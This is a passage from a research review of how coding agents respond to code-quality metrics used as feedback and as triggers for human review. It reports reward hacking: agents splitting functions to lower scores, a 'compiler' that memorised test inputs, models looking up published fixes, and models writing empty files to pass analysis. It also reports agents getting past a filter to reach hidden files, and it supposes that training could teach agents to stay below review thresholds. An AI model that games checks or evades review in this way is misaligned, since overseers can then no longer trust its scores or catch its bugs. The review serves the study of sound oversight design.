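The score was nearly useless as a sign of whether an edit had gone well. Among files whose scores improved with feedback, 39% of the C++ programs, 33% of the Java programs and 22% of the Python programs failed their tests, compared with 40%, 31% and 21% among all files edited with feedback.

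Feedback also changed which edits the agent made. Without it, 41% of the edits in Java and 57% in Python were variable renames. With it, the share of edits that moved part of a function into a new function rose from 6% to 45% in Java and from 5% to 24% in Python. The number of Large Methods fell by 73% to 96%, depending on the language.

The new functions then had to pass data to one another, which created other smells. In Java, instances of Excess Arguments (functions that take too many inputs) rose from 1,080 to 4,825, and Primitive Obsession rose from 2,274 to 6,078. The agent also did this without feedback, but less often, and Excess Arguments in Java rose by 161%, compared with 347% with feedback. Average Code Health still ended up 0.4 to 0.6 points higher with feedback than without it, so the result was a net improvement by that measure.

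With feedback, the remaining failures were harder to notice because a larger share of the failed programs ran but gave wrong answers (50% instead of 40% in C++, 61% instead of 55% in Java, and 73% instead of 69% in Python). On the worst code, the agent was less likely to both improve the score and pass the tests with feedback than without it. This was true of files that started below a Code Health of about 5 in C++, 6 in Java or 7 in Python. Few files scored that low, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.

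Crashes in the CodeScene tool explain part of the drop in passed tests. The tool crashed in 575 of the failed C++ runs, and if about 40% of those runs would otherwise have passed, crashes would account for the whole drop in C++. They can't explain the larger drop in Java, where they affected only 92 runs.

The agent used a single mid-sized model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on short files with no tests to run. A stronger agent that tests its own work would probably break fewer programs. The researchers also gave the agent the tool, the score and different instructions together, so the effect of the score alone is unknown. Code Health was both the target and the measure of success, so the study shows improvement only by CodeScene's rules.

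The agent in the experiment did not always keep trying to lower the score. In one of seven session logs that the researchers read, it failed three times to remove a smell from a search function, concluded that the smell came from the algorithm itself, and stopped.

### Fewer branches or more functions

*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested four newer models and tried to separate real simplification from splitting functions. After each step that changed code, a tool listed the changed functions with a complexity above 6 and prompted the agent to reduce it to 6 or lower. A control group received the same general advice about readable code but no measurements.

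On SlopCodeBench, the measurements almost eliminated erosion (the share of complexity in functions with a complexity above 10). The researchers then recalculated erosion as if every function called from only one place were still part of its caller.

| Model | Erosion with advice only | Drop with complexity feedback | Drop after undoing the splits | Change in total branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
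| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.430 | 0.424 | 0.044 | −16% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.530 | 0.527 | 0.076 | −16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.696 | 0.692 | 0.063 | −14% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.029 | −4% |

For the three models with a lot of erosion to remove, undoing the splits reverses 86% to 91% of the drop in the score. Some of the simplification was real, since these programs also had about 15% fewer branches in total. But the score fell almost to zero, which greatly exaggerates the change.

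Undoing every split is a harsh test, because good programmers divide long functions too. The researchers read 20 of the largest reductions, and 17 had divided the code into named concepts that a test could check separately. In another benchmark, Commit0, where agents rebuild Python libraries from their specifications, DeepSeek and GLM also lowered their erosion scores. But the number of branches in their code hardly changed, so they had mostly moved complexity around. In a third, SWE-EVO, where agents update large existing projects, feedback clearly lowered erosion for only two of the four models.

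Complexity feedback had no detectable effect on how many hidden tests the programs passed, just as the quality prompts in SlopCodeBench lowered the scores without making the code more correct. With feedback, hardly any function would have exceeded a complexity limit of 10, yet between a fifth and a third of the hidden tests on SlopCodeBench still failed. A team using that limit as a trigger for review would have received almost no flags, even though the code was wrong about as often as without feedback.

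Shaw and Beheshti (2026), in *Wily*, report a milder effect on 500 real bug-fixing tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. After each attempted fix, the agent saw how much it had increased complexity and could try again. With Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, complexity grew 10% to 27% less than when the agents saw only test results, while the share of tasks solved fell by less than 1.3 points. The number of lines also grew 8% to 23% less. Splitting functions tends to add lines, so at least some of the improvement in complexity was probably genuine. The agents' fixes still added considerably more complexity than human ones.

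Feedback therefore seems worth having for its own sake, but it makes complexity a poorer trigger for review because the agent has already dealt with the functions the trigger would have flagged.

### Letting the agent raise the limit

Böckeler (2026), in *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, describes a different arrangement, in which the agent may decline to fix a warning if it does so openly. Böckeler had agents rebuild an internal analytics website, with a code checker that limited the length and complexity of functions, among other things. The agent could choose to suppress some warnings if it gave a written reason. If a rewrite seemed unnecessary or impossible, it could also raise a numerical limit, but only slightly, so that the warning would return if the code got worse.

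These exceptions were a good place to start a review. They also showed how much the wording of a warning matters. The agent often raised the complexity limit, and only that limit, although it suggested good rewrites when Böckeler pressed it. Böckeler later discovered that only the complexity warning lacked instructions on how to respond, so the agent had no guidance that raising the limit should be a rare exception.

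When the agent did comply, it often split code usefully, but parts of the website ended up passing long lists of values through chains of ever smaller components. This resembles the rise in Excess Arguments that Hagatulah and colleagues measured. Böckeler's account describes one developer's experience with one application and has no comparison group.

When an agent openly raises a complexity limit or suppresses a warning, the exception is visible in the change, so a team can send every such change to a person for review. A rewrite made only to satisfy the limit doesn't provide that signal. If code can merge only when it is below the limit, an agent with a good reason for a complex function has to disguise the complexity, and reviewers can no longer tell from the score that the function is complex.

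### Passing a check without meeting its purpose

Researchers have studied this problem much more closely for tests than for complexity scores. They call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high score by exploiting how success is measured. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked one feature at a time, while hidden tests checked the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group the results, and a hidden test would do both.

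The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but far fewer of the hidden ones. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. The gap grew with the size of the task. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks that needed fewer than 10,000 lines of code and 100 points for those that needed more than 25,000.

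Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad, because an agent that tried and failed to make the features work together would produce the same gap. The clearest case of hacking was a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs instead of translating programs. A table of stored answers needs very few branches, so it would probably get a very low complexity score.

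Model developers see such behaviour in training as well. The Qwen Team (2026) reports in *The Verification Horizon* that one of its models, trained to pass tests, often passed them by a shortcut such as looking up the published fix. On average over three benchmarks, 29% of its attempts passed the tests and showed signs of a shortcut. When the team penalised suspicious behaviour during training, that figure fell to 0.6%, and the share of attempts that passed without signs of a shortcut rose from 40% to 61%. The team used the same kind of monitor to impose the penalties and to count the shortcuts, so the 61% would include any passing attempts whose shortcuts the monitor couldn't recognise. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on another model, also describes agents that obtained published fixes.

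The Qwen Team also reports a result that is closer to a code metric. In training for web design, a language model scored the agent's work from its code and screenshots, and the agent learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. This did not happen with a judge that scored how the finished page behaved when a program clicked through it. A risk score like Meta's, which comes from a language model that reads each change, could have a similar weakness if agents train against it.

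All of this evidence concerns tests and judges. It makes it more likely that agents would also find ways to lower a complexity or smell score without improving the code, but it isn't direct evidence that they do.

### Rewarding quality scores in training

An agent that is given a score as feedback adapts to it for that task. If a developer uses the score as a reward in training, the model may adapt permanently, even when it works for teams that never show it the score.

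Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme case in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. In early experiments, they rewarded a model only when an analysis program found no faults in its code, and the model learned to write empty files or files with only comments. Such files also have no duplication, no smells and practically no complexity.

They then measured the effect on three models of different sizes, using a tool that checks Python code for problems such as missing type declarations. After training, the share of the smallest model's programs in which the tool found no faults rose from 22% to 99.8%, but the share that passed their tests fell from 20% to 4%. The pass rate of the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters, fell only from 59% to 56%. When the reward also counted tests passed, all three models passed more tests than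 before training, and the tool found no faults in at least 92% of their programs. These models are tiny by current standards, and the tool did not measure complexity or smells in the usual sense.

Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, trained two larger models, both versions of Google's Gemma 4, with a combined reward for code that passed the tests and drew no warnings from static analysis tools. Kadam compared them with the untrained versions, keeping the best of four answers in each case. After training, the code had about a third fewer maintainability warnings per thousand lines, but its cognitive complexity did not measurably change, and human raters gave it about the same marks. The test reward prevented the collapse into empty code, but the warning counts still overstated the improvement.

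Feedback without training gave a similar result. When Kadam returned the tools' warnings to four models, including Claude Opus 5.5, maintainability warnings fell by 61% to 64% compared with a single attempt. An AI judge preferred the resulting code to the single attempt for three of the four models. For all four, however, it preferred the best of several separate attempts, made with the same number of calls, to the code written with feedback.

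Kadam also reviewed 628 earlier studies and describes several in which a model's code passed an analysis tool's checks without satisfying reviewers. In one study, directly relevant to the deleted permission check in Change B, a model repeatedly revised its own code. Adding a static analysis gate raised the rate of hidden degradation from 12.5% to 20.8%, because the tool's rules didn't detect the model's removal of defensive code.

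Some developers are already training models on signals similar to those a review trigger would use. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) includes a reward based on the Python checker Pylint that covers "style and complexity signals". Premise 5 depends on whether complexity and smell scores still predict bugs in code written by a model trained on them, and none of these studies measures that.

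### Deliberate avoidance of review

None of the studies above reports an agent lowering a complexity, duplication or smell score to escape human review. However, they weren't designed to detect this, because a better score never meant less review in their experiments, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that agents don't do it.

The closest evidence is of agents getting around barriers other than code scores. In the experiments by Chapados and colleagues, agents routinely got past a filter meant to keep them away from hidden files, and the researchers had to discard 36 runs that had reached hidden material or finished library code. Stronger isolation on the other two benchmarks blocked every attempt. Kadam quotes a case from the training of a leading model in which an agent planned to "circumvent the tests". These agents were trying to complete a task or earn a reward, not to get past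 a reviewer.

Training could produce something like avoidance without any such plan. The Qwen Team trains models on the reactions of software engineers, treating a complaint as a bad sign and a new request as a sign that the engineer accepted the previous work. Suppose a team uses complexity to decide which changes get a second reviewer. Changes just below the limit will then draw fewer objections than equally flawed changes above it, because fewer people read them. A model trained on those reactions would learn to stay below the limit, even if nobody told it about the limit. Nobody has reported this, but it requires only a trigger that works and a developer who trains on the results of reviews.

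*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against treating every better score as a sign of gaming. A drop in complexity after a model upgrade may just mean that the new model writes simpler code.

### How far an agent controls each indicator

An agent can only distort an indicator that its own choices affect. The ranking below is based on how each indicator is produced. Experiments support the rows on complexity and Code Health, but nobody has tested the whole ranking.

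| Indicator | The agent's control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic and cognitive complexity | Nearly complete | The agent decides how to divide the code into functions. |
| Size and spread of one change | Nearly complete | The agent can often divide the same work among several changes. |
| Duplication, smells and Code Health | High | The agent writes the code that they measure, but removing one smell may create another. |
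| A language model's risk score | High, but harder to predict | The model reads the code and description that the agent writes. |
| Churn and number of earlier edits to a file | Low for one change | Most of the record already exists, but an agent's own edits add to it over time. |
| Earlier incidents in a file or folder | Very low | The agent can't alter past events, though a new file has no record of its own. |
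| Importance of the service, number of callers | Very low | These depend mainly on how the rest of the company uses the code. |

Change size is easy to lower even with good intentions. Meta's warning for risky diffs advises developers to split them. Each half may then get a lower score, although together they do exactly what the original did. A team can avoid this by adding up the size of all the changes that belong to one task.

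Meta's regression partly makes up for the missing record of a new file by also using incidents in the same folder.

The agent has the least control over history and criticality, and history has also been the best predictor of defects in human-written code. The agent has the most control over complexity, which has been the worst predictor. The number of callers has had less testing as a predictor, but Böckeler suggests using it to decide how closely to review a change, for example by taking more care when ten or more other places in the code call the changed file.

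### Keeping a trigger useful

A team could hide the trigger's measure from its agents. Hidden measures are good at exposing superficial success, as the hidden tests in SpecBench show, and they can also confirm real improvement. In the SlopCodeBench runs by Chapados and colleagues, the agents never saw the measures of verbosity or of how much code the hidden tests exercised, yet both mostly improved along with complexity.

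But a trigger that people use every day is hard to keep secret. An agent or its developer can learn a lot about it from which changes get flagged, and complexity is easy to calculate. Human authors and reviewers also need to know why a change was flagged, as Google found when it showed developers bug predictions they couldn't act on. A hidden measure is therefore more practical for an occasional audit than for the trigger.

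Using one set of measures for feedback and another for the trigger seems more promising. The agent can receive complexity and smell warnings, which help it write tidier code, while incident history and the importance of the service determine who reads the change. The two sets have to be substantially different. Using cyclomatic complexity for feedback and cognitive complexity for the trigger would offer little protection, because removing or splitting up branches lowers both. Averaging all the measures doesn't help either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that the average becomes another target, and suggests that a group other than the one that ships the agent could own one of the measures.

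Separate measures can also reveal harm that a single one would not show. When Chapados and colleagues gave agents feedback only on which lines their tests had missed, test coverage improved, but erosion rose on SlopCodeBench for three of the four models.

Whichever measures a team chooses, it still needs to check outcomes. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes a month, of which 60 have bugs, and its complexity trigger flags 100 changes, 15 of them buggy. The team then starts giving the scores to its agents. The next month, the trigger flags only 10 changes, 2 of them buggy. If 60 changes still have bugs, recall has fallen from 25% to about 3%. The trigger could still seem to have improved, because precision has risen from 15% to 20% and reviewers have much less to read.

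The flagged changes alone can't reveal this drop, so the team still needs to trace incidents to their causes or sample unflagged changes. Outcomes are also harder for an agent to influence than scores. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) makes this argument for a benchmark based on how thousands of developers respond to review comments, since gaming it would require changing how all those people behave. One team's incident record is much smaller and may take months to show that a trigger has stopped working.

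The Qwen Team concludes from its training experiments that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve. If the same is true of triggers, a team should repeat the outcome check whenever it changes the model or the feedback the agent receives, and drop the trigger if flagged changes are no buggier than unflagged ones.
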